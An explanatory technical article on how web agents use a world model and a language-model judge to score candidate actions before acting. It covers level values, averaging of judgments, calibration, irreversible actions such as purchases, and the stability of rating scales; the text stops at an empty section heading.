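# Scoring an AI Agent's Proposed Actions with a Language Model Judge

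## What it means to score an action before it is taken

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in an environment such as a website, a phone or a code base. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screenshot, and replies with an action, such as clicking a link, typing text or stopping. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the next observation. The simplest agents take the first action they generate. Others check an action before taking it. One language model call predicts what the action would lead to, and a second call rates that prediction.

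Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for the cheapest one-terabyte external drive in an online shop. The shop's home page shows a featured drive for $89 with a "Buy now" button, and the agent proposes three clicks: the "Electronics" category, the "Office Products" category, and "Buy now". Each click is a candidate action, which the agent has proposed but not taken. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two category links to explain WebDreamer, the web agent it introduces.

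A world model predicts what the environment will look like after an action. World models for games and robots often output images or numbers, but for language-model agents the world model is usually also a language model, and it writes a description of the predicted outcome. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, stresses that this description is counterfactual, meaning that it describes the page that would appear if the agent clicked, without requiring a click. The judge is a language model that assesses the predicted outcome, here by choosing one of a few levels such as success, on track or failure.

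| Candidate action | Predicted outcome | Level a careful judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Electronics" | A category page with a link to storage devices | On track |
| Click "Office Products" | A page of paper, pens and printers | Failure |
| Click "Buy now" | An order confirmation for the $89 drive, with $89 charged to the saved card | Failure: nobody has compared prices |

The order confirmation in the last row looks like the end of a shopping task, so a judge that overlooked the word "cheapest" would label it a success and send the agent straight to the purchase.

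One language model can fill the roles of agent, world model and judge under different prompts. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), for example, the same model proposes the actions and, in a separate call, scores the predictions.

### The loop

Li and colleagues call the usual pattern "propose–simulate–score". With the action itself included, it has four steps:

1. The agent proposes several candidate actions. In *How To Train Your World Model* a single call returns them in order of preference. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, instead sample twenty answers from the agent and keep the five actions that come up most often.
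2. The world model takes the current observation and one candidate, and writes a predicted outcome. It handles each candidate separately, so its text about "Buy now" does not depend on its text about "Electronics".
3. The judge reads the task, the history so far and the predicted outcome, and returns a level. A program converts the level into a number, the score.
4. The program carries out the candidate with the highest score on the real site. The agent receives the real next page, and the loop starts again.

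Gu and colleagues write the choice as

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a)),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $A_t$ the set of candidate actions, $\text{sim}$ the world model and $\text{score}$ the judge. They take the scheme from model predictive control, a method in control engineering: look ahead, carry out only the first action of the best plan, then look again. Looking again matters, because the real page replaces the predicted one at every step and a wrong prediction does not automatically feed into the next.

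Because the formula always picks the highest-scoring candidate, the agent acts even when every candidate is bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by setting a minimum score. If no candidate reaches it, the program sends the judge's written reasons to the agent, the agent proposes new candidates, and the program predicts and scores again. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent takes the best candidate it has found, even if its score is below the minimum.

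In 2023, researchers combined the ingredients of this approach on puzzles and reasoning problems. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, prompted a single language model both to choose reasoning steps and to predict the state after each one. One of their rewards was the probability the model gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether a step was correct. In the same month, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had a model rate partial solutions of an arithmetic puzzle as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". They turned these ratings into values, which they said need only be "approximately helpful". In 2024, Koh and colleagues extended the work to web agents, using a judge to guide a search through real pages. Gu and colleagues and *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) had language models predict the pages instead.

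### Actions that nobody can take back

A web agent can sometimes undo a wrong step without consequences, as a puzzle solver can, and the search method of Koh and colleagues relies on this. Their agent tries candidate actions, and the judge scores the resulting pages. The agent then returns to the most promising page by resetting the website and replaying the clicks that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. Judging real pages is an advantage over judging predicted ones, but the method needs a website that the experimenter can reset.

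A live online shop cannot be reset. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this and say that real use would have to keep destructive actions out of the search. They define these as actions, such as placing an order, that irreversibly change the state of the website and are difficult to backtrack from. Gu and colleagues add creating an account and changing privacy settings, and their main argument for predicting outcomes before acting is that such actions are common on the web. *Web Agents with World Models* opens with the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket.

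*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's epistemic state, which is its context and accumulated information, from the world state, which is whatever its actions have changed outside. A program can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the end off the context. If it does so after the agent clicks "Buy now", the agent has no record of the purchase, but the order is still placed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly contrasts agents with chatbots, whose wrong answers a user can notice and discard before anything outside the conversation has changed.

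Classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it, calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, and later work treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, whoever is acting must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The $89 order fails at least the third requirement as soon as the shop receives it. A cancellation with a full refund would be what Waghmare and Sufi call compensation, which leaves some difference that the buyer is willing to accept.

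They also insist that reversibility is separate from the severity of a mistake and the model's confidence. In the loop above, a mistaken click on "Office Products" wastes one step, because the agent sees the wrong page and goes back, but a mistaken click on "Buy now" costs $89 or requires dealing with customer service. The rule "take the highest score" treats both clicks the same way. Unless the designer adds a rule for destructive actions, the only protection is the judge's assessment of the predicted outcome.

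### What the judge looks at

The simplest arrangement uses no world model. The judge is given only the current page and the proposed action, such as "click Buy now", and rates the action. Gu and colleagues built this variant as a comparison, to test whether any benefit of their agent came from the predictions or merely from ranking the candidates. This approach takes little compute, and no false prediction can distort the rating. But the judge has to infer the consequences itself, and the wording of an action often leaves them unclear. *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou et al., 2025) points out that clicking on a flight may mean looking at the price or committing to the booking. Similarly, "Buy now" opens a basket page in one shop and charges the card in another.

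Predicting an action's outcome lets the judge compare the predicted consequences with the task, but it also adds a second source of error. If the world model predicts a harmless basket page and the real shop charges the card, the judge can assess that prediction correctly and still be wrong about the click. Designers therefore write warnings into the judge's prompt. WebDreamer's prompt includes the warning that predicted changes may not match the real website and that unreasonable ones probably mean failure. The prompt in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) describes the predictions as "uncertain suggestions, not facts".

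A judge can also assess a finished trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. The judge then has a record of what happened, including the final page. Most of the evidence on judges' reliability comes from finished trajectories. They are convenient to study because a human expert can use the same record to decide whether the agent did the task, then compare answers with the judge. Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites that both Gu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues use, relies on this kind of judge to decide which attempts succeeded.

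Good results in judging finished trajectories do not necessarily carry over to candidate actions, because the judge of a finished trajectory has hindsight. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) trains a world model to rate an action before the agent executes it, using examples that pair an action with a label and an explanation. A separate auditing model checks these examples. It may use the complete trajectory, including the later steps and the final result, to decide whether the label is right, but the explanation may contain only what was knowable before the action.

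Scoring an attempt after it is finished is also too late to prevent harm. Koh and colleagues consider letting an agent run several complete attempts and having the judge pick the best one, but object that the agent must finish each attempt before the judge can score it. A shopping agent that worked this way could place three orders before the judge picked the right one. Their own judge scores an attempt partway through, using the pages reached so far, so its score is based on real observations but not on the final outcome.

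### What the number means

Koh and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all assign the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 to nearly the same levels, but they describe the scores in ways that support different conclusions. Koh and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of expected reward, Gu and colleagues as an indication of progress toward completing the task, and Shen and colleagues as a confidence score.

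On the weakest reading, a score only ranks the candidate actions. If "Electronics" scores 0.8 and "Office Products" 0.3, the agent clicks "Electronics", and it would do the same with any other scores in that order, such as 0.08 and 0.03. The judge's numbers in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* are best read this way. The judge gives every candidate a cost from 0 to 100, where lower is better, based on both expected progress and the value of the information the action would reveal. A cost of 30 has no unit, but it ranks a candidate ahead of one with a cost of 60. Yao and colleagues also tried a method without numerical scores, in which the model compares several partial solutions and votes for the most promising.

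As a measure of progress, the three-level score is very coarse. The page that opens after clicking "Electronics" counts as on track and gets 0.5, as do a list of drives sorted by price, several clicks later, and a checkout page with the right drive in the basket. A score of 0.5 covers everything between the first useful click and the last, so it does not mean that the task is half done.

Probability of success is the most useful interpretation of a score and the hardest to justify. Koh and colleagues define their score as the expected reward of the current state, where the reward is 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 if it has not. If $p$ is the probability that the state is a goal state, the expected reward is $1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1 - p) = p$, so by this definition the score is a probability. However, the levels do not fit the definition. The page behind "Electronics" is clearly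 not the goal, so its expected reward should be close to 0. It gets 0.5 so that the search can rank promising pages above dead ends. This is a sensible reason to choose 0.5, but the number is not based on how often such pages lead to success.

The score could mean the probability that the agent will eventually succeed after taking the action. Deng and colleagues formalize something close to this as a value function, the reward an agent can expect to collect from a state onward, which in their notation depends on the goal, the environment and the agent. A capable agent might turn the click on "Electronics" into the right purchase nine times out of ten, and a weak one three times out of ten. The predicted page and the judge's "on track" rating are the same for both agents.

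Some systems start from probabilities. The world model in *MLE-World* (2026) predicts how a machine-learning program will run, including what type of error it will raise. The system then computes its confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible outcomes. These probabilities are the model's own estimates and can be too high or too low.

The 0.5 in "On track = 0.5" is a number that a designer assigned to a progress label. To interpret it as a probability, someone has to collect many actions that scored 0.5, let the agent continue from each, and count how many attempts succeed. If 60 out of 200 do, a score of 0.5 means a 30% chance of success for that agent on those tasks. Researchers call the match between scores and such frequencies calibration. An agent that only has to choose between "Electronics" and "Office Products" doesn't need calibrated scores, because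 it only needs to know which score is higher. Calibration is necessary for a rule such as "click Buy now only if the chance of success is at least 90%", which treats the score as a probability.

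## From a predicted outcome to a number

The usual way of turning a judge's answers into a score comes from Koh and colleagues, whose judge looks at pages the agent has actually reached. Gu and colleagues applied it to predicted outcomes in WebDreamer, and Deng and colleagues did the same in SimuRA. The steps hardly differ between real and predicted pages:

1. A program puts the task, the agent's history and the outcome into a prompt.
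2. The judge writes down its reasoning and answers two questions. Is this outcome a success or a failure? If it is a failure, is the agent on the right track?
3. The program converts the answers into a level value: 1 for success, 0.5 for on track and 0 for failure.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 and averages the level values. Koh and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both use 20 repetitions. The average is the score.
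5. Once every candidate has a score, the program picks the highest.

### What the judge reads and answers

Koh and colleagues' prompt contains the user's request, the most recent screenshots, the list of actions so far, the current web address and any reply the agent has given the user. It also defines success differently for different kinds of task. If the user wants information, the agent must have stopped and reported it, so reaching a page that displays the answer does not count as success. If the user wants to reach a certain item, the last screenshot must show that item and not a list of search results. If the user wants to change something, the agent must have committed the change. The prompt's example of a failure is a review that the agent has written but not posted.

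By these standards, almost every page on the way to the goal is a failure. A shopping agent looking at a list of drives sorted by price has failed so far, and so has one looking at printers. Koh and colleagues adapted their prompt from an earlier judge that could answer only "success" or "failure" and so would have scored both pages 0. To get a finer score, they added the question of whether the agent is on the right track.

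| Success or failure? | On the right track? | Level value |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Either answer | 1 |
| Failure | Yes | 0.5 |
| Failure | No | 0 |
| Unreadable answer | Unreadable answer | 0 |

The last row covers replies that the program cannot parse. Some such replies are expected, because the prompt asks for two lines and then shows a three-line format. Counting them as 0 treats a formatting slip as evidence against the action. *How To Train Your World Model* handles a related problem by skipping the scoring. If the world model fails to produce a usable prediction for even one candidate, the agent takes the action it had itself ranked first. This keeps a broken prediction from counting against a good action, but it also leaves that step unchecked, even if the agent's first choice is "Buy now".

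### How much repetition helps

Koh and colleagues measured how much repeated judgments help on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark built on self-hosted copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. They ran the agent on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and changed only the judge that guided its search.

| Judge guiding the search | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 49 | 24.5% |
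| GPT-4o, 1 judgment per page | 57 | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, 20 judgments per page | 60 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 judgments per page | 65 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments per page | 74 | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's true reward | 87 | 43.5% |

With the true reward standing in for a perfect judge, the agent scored 19 percentage points higher than it did without search. A single GPT-4o judgment per page added 4 points, and 20 judgments added 12.5. Each step, from no judge to one judgment, from one to five and from five to 20, gained eight or nine tasks. Those gains are small in a sample of 200, so the steady rise is better evidence than any one of them.

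Koh and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced noise. The judge reasons afresh each time and sometimes reasons badly, and averaging reduces the effect of the bad runs. Averaging also makes the score finer. A single judgment has only three possible scores, so many pages tie, while the average of twenty judgments has 41, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

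The true reward gave the best result even though it returns 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with no credit for progress. This search could visit up to 20 pages before committing itself and could go back from any of them, so a score that identifies the goal helps even if it ranks the pages along the way poorly. An agent on a live shopping site has to choose one click without exploring like this first, and a perfect judge that scores only 0 or 1 would usually give all its candidates 0. That agent therefore relies mostly on the "on track" level to tell its candidates apart.

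The judge was also more useful for guiding the agent's actions than for choosing among its finished attempts. When Koh and colleagues let the agent finish several attempts and had the same judge choose the best, the success rate levelled off at about 30% after around seven attempts. They estimated that scoring a page costs about half as much as proposing the next action, because the prompt for proposing actions is longer.

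### Three actions with twenty judgments each

Suppose the shopping agent has reached a list of drives and is considering three actions. Action A sorts the list by price, action B puts the drive at the top of the list into the basket, and action C opens a panel of filters. The judge rates each predicted outcome 20 times. In this invented example the results are:

| Action | Success | On track | Failure | Score if on track = 0.5 | Score if on track = 0.3 | Score if on track = 0.7 |
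|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sort by price | 2 | 12 | 6 | **0.40** | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| B: put top drive in basket | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.35 | **0.33** | 0.37 |
| C: open filters | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.225 | **0.525** |

With the standard level values, the score of A is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + 12 \cdot 0.5 + 6 \cdot 0}{20} = 0.40,$$

and the agent sorts the list.

How firm is A's lead of 0.05 over B? The answer depends on how much single judgments vary. The variance of a judgment is the average of the squared level values minus the square of the average. For A it is $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 0.25 - 0.40^2 = 0.09$. For B it is $0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.25 - 0.35^2 = 0.2025$. B's judgments vary more because they are mostly ones and zeros. The standard error of the gap, which is its typical random error, is

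$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.2025}{20}} \approx 0.12.$$

The gap is less than half its standard error. If the shares in the table are the judge's true probabilities and the program draws 20 new judgments for each action, A comes out ahead about 63% of the time, B about 30%, and the two tie in the remaining 7%.

A common rule of thumb asks for a gap of at least two standard errors. For a gap of 0.05 the standard error would have to fall to 0.025, which takes

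$$n = \frac{0.09 + 0.2025}{0.025^2} \approx 470$$

judgments of each action instead of 20. The random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving it takes four times as many. Few designers would pay for 470 calls per candidate at every step, which is one reason to compute an expected rating from the model's own probabilities, as a later section describes.

More judgments would not settle the choice between A and B anyway, because it also depends on the 0.5. If "on track" is worth 0.3, B wins with 0.33 against 0.28 for A. If it is worth 0.7, C edges ahead of A. Writing $v$ for the value of "on track", the three scores are

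$$A = 0.1 + 0.6v, \qquad B = 0.3 + 0.1v, \qquad C = 0.75v.$$

B wins when $v$ is below 0.4, A wins between 0.4 and about 0.67, and C wins above that. Setting the outer levels to 1 and 0 does not affect the ranking, because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the order of the averages unchanged. With three levels, the designer's choice of $v$ is therefore the only one that affects the ranking, and a scale with more levels would add others.

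A designer can also measure $v$ instead of choosing it. If the agent goes on to succeed from 30% of the states that the judge calls on track, as in the earlier example, $v$ is 0.3 and B is the better choice, provided that outcomes labeled "success" really are successes. Since B only puts a drive in the basket, a mistake is easy to undo. If B were "Buy now", a designer would want to know, before letting the agent click, why the judge called it a failure in 12 of 20 judgments. The score of 0.35 does not reveal that disagreement, since C has nearly the same score even though the judge never called it a success.

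The rule for unreadable answers can also decide which action wins when scores are close. Suppose two of A's twelve "on track" replies were unreadable. Counting them as 0 lowers A's score to 0.35, and C wins. Leaving them out and averaging the other 18 gives A 0.39, and A still wins.

### From real pages to predicted ones

In WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues keep the three levels, but their judge instead gets the current screenshot and a written description of the changes the world model predicts. It decides whether the page with those changes would be a successful end to the task. The program averages over several predictions for each action as well as several judgments.

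WebDreamer's prompt includes an instruction to treat unreasonable predictions as probable failures. A score near 0 can therefore mean either that the action leads to a useless page or that the world model described a page no real shop would have, in which case the action itself may be good. The instruction also doesn't catch false predictions that look plausible, such as a false but ordinary-looking basket page.

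Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which takes its first proposed action without checking it. Both ran on GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Search on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (100 of its 300 tasks) | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not possible |
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |

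Search on real pages is impossible on the first two benchmarks because they use live websites. On VisualWebArena, which allows a direct comparison, search on real pages solved slightly more tasks than WebDreamer but took much longer. It averaged 786 seconds per shopping task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the reactive agent.

The gain on Online-Mind2Web is 11 tasks out of 100. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the success rates differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best on its own. The benchmark's automatic judge also agreed with human graders only 85% of the time. The overall evidence for WebDreamer is stronger because it scored higher on all three benchmarks.

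These success rates are out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 61% for OpenAI's Operator and 56% for Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on the full set of Online-Mind2Web tasks, with human graders. The GPT-4o experiments are still useful for comparing the same model with and without some part of the procedure, but they don't show how large those differences would be with a current model.

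In one internal comparison, Gu and colleagues tested the variant without a world model on shopping tasks from VisualWebArena. It did only slightly better than the reactive agent and much worse than the full system. They conclude that the simulation is crucial. The result fits that view, but the full system also gives the judge more text, and only a placebo-controlled test of the kind described in a later section can show whether the content of the predictions matters.

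The judge in that comparison was prompted rather than trained, and a trained judge may have less need for a predicted outcome. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) trains a judge for agents that do machine-learning engineering. The judge learns from the results of executed actions to predict a new action's reward before the action runs, without first describing its outcome.

Gu and colleagues also removed a filtering step, in which a language model discards clearly irrelevant candidates before the simulation, and success fell. They found that simulating every candidate adds noise when the right action is already obvious. The example above suggests that this happens because each additional candidate brings its own random error and the program picks the highest-scoring one, so a useless action can win if its judgments happen to be too favorable.

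Looking further ahead did not help either. WebDreamer normally predicts the result of one action, but it can also imagine further actions on the predicted pages and have the judge score the whole sequence. With two or three steps, the agent still beat the reactive baseline on Online-Mind2Web, but by less than with one. Gu and colleagues traced the decline to the imagined actions. The model tended to propose whatever would complete the task, even if the predicted page had no button for it. After clicking "Office Products", for instance, it might propose clicking a storage-devices link that the page of printers does not have. The imagined sequences for good and bad first clicks then all looked "somewhat correct", and their scores moved closer together, so even a judge that rates each sequence sensibly can give the agent little basis for choosing between them.

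### An accuracy test that counts ties as correct

Gu and colleagues built a small test from 44 web tasks to compare world models without running a whole agent each time. At 141 points in these tasks, they paired the correct action with one or more wrong ones, 279 in all. A world model predicted the outcome of each action, and the usual judge scored the predictions. They then counted how often the correct action scored at least as high as the wrong one, and reported the results at three levels of strictness.

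| World model | Correct pairs (of 279) | Points with every pair correct (of 141) | Tasks with every point correct (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 80.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.4% | 80.9% | 50.0% |
| Dreamer-7B | 88.5% | 83.0% | 52.3% |

Qwen2-VL-7B is a small open model, and Dreamer-7B is the version of it that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million web interactions. The high figures can be misleading because "at least as well" counts a tie as correct. A judge that called every outcome "on track" would score 100% in all three columns without helping the agent.

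Suppose that, of actions A and B, A is correct. With one judgment each, A scores higher than B 43% of the time, lower 30% of the time, and ties 27% of the time, so the accuracy under the test's rule is 70%. With 20 judgments each, A scores higher 63% of the time and ties 7% of the time. The judge is now considerably more useful to the agent, but its accuracy under the test's rule is still 70%. Counting a tie as half correct, as if the agent tossed a coin, gives an accuracy of 57% with one judgment each and 66% with 20.

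This may partly explain why the test barely separates world models that perform quite differently in use. The untrained Qwen model matches GPT-4o in the middle column, but when it supplied the predictions for WebDreamer, the agent solved 31% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks instead of 37%, and did no better than the reactive agent on VisualWebArena. The three models differ by a single task in the last column. Still, Gu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between that column and success on Mind2Web-Live across the models they tested, so the measure has some predictive value. They used the test to choose between versions of a world model, with the judge held fixed. Anyone who adapts it to compare judges should report ties separately, because a judge can raise its accuracy by giving tied scores.

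### The same levels in other agents

The judge in SimuRA, which Deng and colleagues call the critic, answers the same two questions as Koh and colleagues' judge, but it reads only text: a summary of the agent's history and a description of the predicted page. Deng and colleagues ask 20 times for a different reason, which is to "capture the fine-grained differences between states". The judge usually gives the same answer for two pages that are both on track. If it occasionally calls one a success and occasionally calls the other a failure, their average scores differ.

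That works only as far as the variation in the judge's verdicts reflects a real difference. Suppose "sort by price" gets two successes in 20 runs. The extra 0.05 is information if the judge gave those verdicts because the cheapest drive will appear at the top, but it is noise if the judge misread the prediction in those two runs, and the average is the same in both cases.

On FlightQA, a set of 90 flight-search questions, SimuRA answered 32.2% correctly, while a version that committed to its first plan, without predictions or a critic, answered 14.4%, a difference of 16 questions. SimuRA was also less likely to get stuck repeating an action. But it has both a world model and a critic that the other version lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's contribution. Deng and colleagues, who ran these experiments in late 2024, noticed that their planner did worse on another set of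 questions with newer versions of GPT-4o, perhaps because further training had changed how the model responds to the same prompts. A designer who tunes level values or thresholds to one version of a model should check them again when the version changes.

A judge can also use three levels without averaging anything. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about industrial equipment, such as whether a chiller needs a new work order. A planner writes a list of steps. A simulator predicts the result of the first step, then of the first two together, and so on. After each prediction, a critic returns one of three levels (accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished), a yes-or-no answer to whether the user's question can be answered now, and a short rationale. The program stops adding steps as soon as the answer is yes and the level is accomplished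 or partially accomplished.

A partial result can therefore end the check. The critic's yes or no counts it either as a complete result or as nothing, whereas Koh and colleagues handle this case with a score of 0.5. If the critic's reply is unreadable, the program tries to recover the part between the first and last curly brackets. If that fails, it assumes "not accomplished" and carries on. Here a formatting error leads to an unnecessary step, whereas in a search the same default can push a good page down the ranking.

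Over 261 scenarios, SPIN reduced executed steps from 1,061 to 623, and the average share of steps accomplished rose from 0.638 to 0.706. Its rule accepts partial results, but on the 95 scenarios that Ozaki and Patel examined in detail, premature endings were equally common with and without SPIN, at about 25%. They still warn that the critic can be miscalibrated and halt too soon. The worked examples in its prompt give some reason for concern, because they all show an accomplished task with the answer yes, and none shows a plan that should continue.

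Sometimes a prediction makes the judge unnecessary. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares candidate actions in text-based environments while it trains an agent. In one of these environments, ScienceWorld, the observations state when an episode has ended. If the world model predicts such an ending, the program takes the outcome from the prediction and uses the critic only for the other candidates. Shops give no equivalent signal. An order confirmation for the $89 drive shows that the purchase is complete but not whether a cheaper drive was available, so a judge still has to score the outcome.

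### Errors that every judgment shares

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs from one judgment to the next. Suppose a single judgment misses the correct value by a fixed amount $b$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of an average over $n$ independent judgments is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

More judgments shrink the second term toward zero and leave the first untouched.

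If the judge overlooks the word "cheapest" in every run, "Buy now" gets 20 successes out of 20, for a score of 1.00 and an estimated standard error of zero. By the arithmetic used for A and B, this would be the most certain result possible, even though it favors the wrong action. Agreement between runs shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is right, because all 20 runs use the same model, prompt, and predicted page.

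With 20 judgments per page, Koh and colleagues' agent reached a success rate of 30.0% with LLaVA as the judge and 37.0% with GPT-4o. Both judges had the same amount of averaging, so the difference probably comes mostly from errors that averaging cannot remove. Part of it may come from the input, since LLaVA could take only the current screenshot and GPT-4o also had earlier ones.

An error that affects all candidates' scores equally doesn't change their ranking. A judge that scores every action 0.1 too high still picks the same one, although it would let too many actions pass a fixed threshold. The ranking becomes less accurate when the judge's errors favor one kind of action, such as actions leading to pages that look like the end of a task. Picking the highest score makes this worse, because the top candidate tends to be one that the judge has overrated.

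With predicted outcomes, the prediction is something else that judgments can share. Suppose the world model is unsure about "Buy now". Half the time it predicts a harmless basket page, which the judge reliably calls on track, and half the time it predicts a completed order, which the judge reliably calls a failure. If the program draws one prediction and judges it 20 times, the score is 0.5 or 0, depending on a coin toss. If it draws 20 predictions and judges each once, the score will be close to 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06. For $M$ predictions with $N$ judgments each, the random part of the variance is

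$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{MN},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance that comes from the world model and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance that comes from the judge. Extra judgments of the same prediction reduce only the second term. For a fixed number of judge calls it is therefore better to spread them over many predictions, as long as predictions are affordable.

Even many predictions can share an error if the world model lacks relevant information. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this kind of planning in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players submit their orders at the same time. The agent sampled several possible sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the best. This helped mainly when the model also knew the other players' orders. Without them, the agent gained almost nothing, and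 the model predicted better results for the agent's plans than they achieved in the game.

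## Choosing how many levels the judge may use

Some judges use finer scales than the three levels of WebDreamer's judge. *How To Train Your World Model* uses an integer from 1 to 10, and *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* uses a cost from 0 to 100. *InSTA* (2025), which describes a way to train web agents across 150,000 websites, uses the judge's estimate of the probability that the agent succeeded.

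Named levels have three practical advantages. First, a designer can define each one in words. It is possible to write down what counts as "on track" and check an answer against that definition, but it is hard to say what separates a 62 from a 67. The prompt behind the 0–100 cost describes only one number in words, 100 as "very poor", and the judge has to infer the rest. Second, a program can easily find one of a few fixed phrases in a reply. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2025) uses four levels, from "Complete Failure" to "Completely Optimal", to rate how well a web agent worked, and a program reads the rating from between two tags. Third, small random differences between runs disappear. A judge that would have answered 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53 in three runs answers "on track" each time.

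The main argument against levels is that they discard information. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, point out that two answers of clearly different quality can both get 4 out of 5. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, object that a single true-or-false label also merges separate questions, such as how much of a task the agent has completed and how confident the judge is. Their judge of computer-use agents gives seven scores from 0 to 100, and a small statistical model combines them into one.

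Designers often hope that the third advantage will make scores stable, but it does so only in some places on the scale.

### How rounding hides noise and enlarges it

Suppose the judge's estimate of progress, between 0 and 1, varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the judge gives the level nearest to that estimate. With three levels, the boundaries are at 0.25 and 0.75. With five levels, worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The table shows the average score for each of three pages, followed by the standard deviation of a single judgment.

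| Average impression | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.12 |
| 0.73 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |

Rounding removes almost all the noise when the judge's impression falls in the middle of a level, so the page at 0.50 is rated "on track" in practically every run. Near a boundary, rounding amplifies the noise, because a shift in the impression from 0.74 to 0.76 raises the score by 0.5. The page at 0.73 is rated "on track" in about 66% of runs and "success" in the other 34%, which turns a variation of 0.05 in the impression into a variation of 0.24 in the score.

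Rounding also removes real differences. With three levels, the pages at 0.50 and 0.60 get the same score however many times the judge answers, even though the second page is better. Five levels separate them but add a new boundary between them. Adding levels creates more boundaries and makes the jump in score at each one smaller, and the designer cannot know in advance which pages will lie close to a boundary.

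### Four kinds of stability

A claim that a judge's scores are stable could refer to any of four things:

| What changes | What a stable judge does |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the program repeats the same call | Gives the same level again |
| The wording of the prompt, but not its meaning | Gives the same level despite a typo or a synonym |
| The scale | Puts the page at the same relative position on both scales |
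| The judge model | Gives the same level as the other model |

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. At a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, a judge may give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, but a different answer when someone fixes a typo in that prompt.

Even on an integer scale, a judge can give the same answer different ratings from one run to the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models rate answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. The most consistent models gave their own most frequent rating in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same judgment in all three runs for 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set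 of open-ended questions.

Judges of agents can be more consistent when they look at concrete behavior. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) measures how well a judge's repeated scores of the same records of agents' work agree. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was above 0.70 for nearly all criteria. It reached 0.93 for whether the agent worked efficiently and was lower for the quality of its plan.

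An agent that takes the highest-scoring action needs the same action to come top each time the judge scores the options, which is harder to achieve than keeping individual scores the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a judge that scored eight successive versions of each of 39 tables three times. The judge gave 68.6% of the versions the same score all three times, but the top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, stayed the same for only 41% of the tables.

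Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the variation. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. But temperature hardly changed how harshly each judge graded, so the steadier scores were no closer to the human ones. A temperature of zero can also hide borderline cases. The page at 0.73 above gets mixed answers at temperature 0.7, but at zero it may get "on track" every time.

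### Changing the scale

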